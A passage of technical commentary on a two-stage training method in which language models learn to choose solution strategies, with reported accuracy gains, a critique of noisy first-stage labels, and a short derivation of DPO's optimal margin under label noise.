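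In the second stage, the model corrects solutions that score below 0.4, with instructions to fix local mistakes and keep the original strategy. The team keeps a corrected solution only if its score rises. Local repairs do not raise the score of a fundamentally flawed solution, so such solutions tend to drop out of the correction data, and the model has to learn to avoid their strategies in the first stage. Across seven starting models, accuracy at choosing the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%, while accuracy on problems like those in training rose by at most 6.6 percentage points. Evidently, choosing a good strategy is not enough to solve most of the problems that the models were failing. Mohsin and colleagues report further gains from combining their method with step-level supervision, as expected if the two address different failures.

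The first-stage labels are less certain than they look because the model writes only one solution per strategy. A good strategy can lose because of a single mistake in execution, even though the two stages were supposed to separate the quality of a strategy from the quality of its execution. Several attempts per strategy would give a fairer comparison.

Unreliable labels weaken preference training even when the formula is sound. If a share e of the labels on many similar pairs is wrong, DPO's loss is lowest when the margin β(ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻)) in favour of the truly better response equals log((1 − e)/e). The best margin is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.4 when 40% are wrong. When half are wrong, it is zero, so the model learns no preference.
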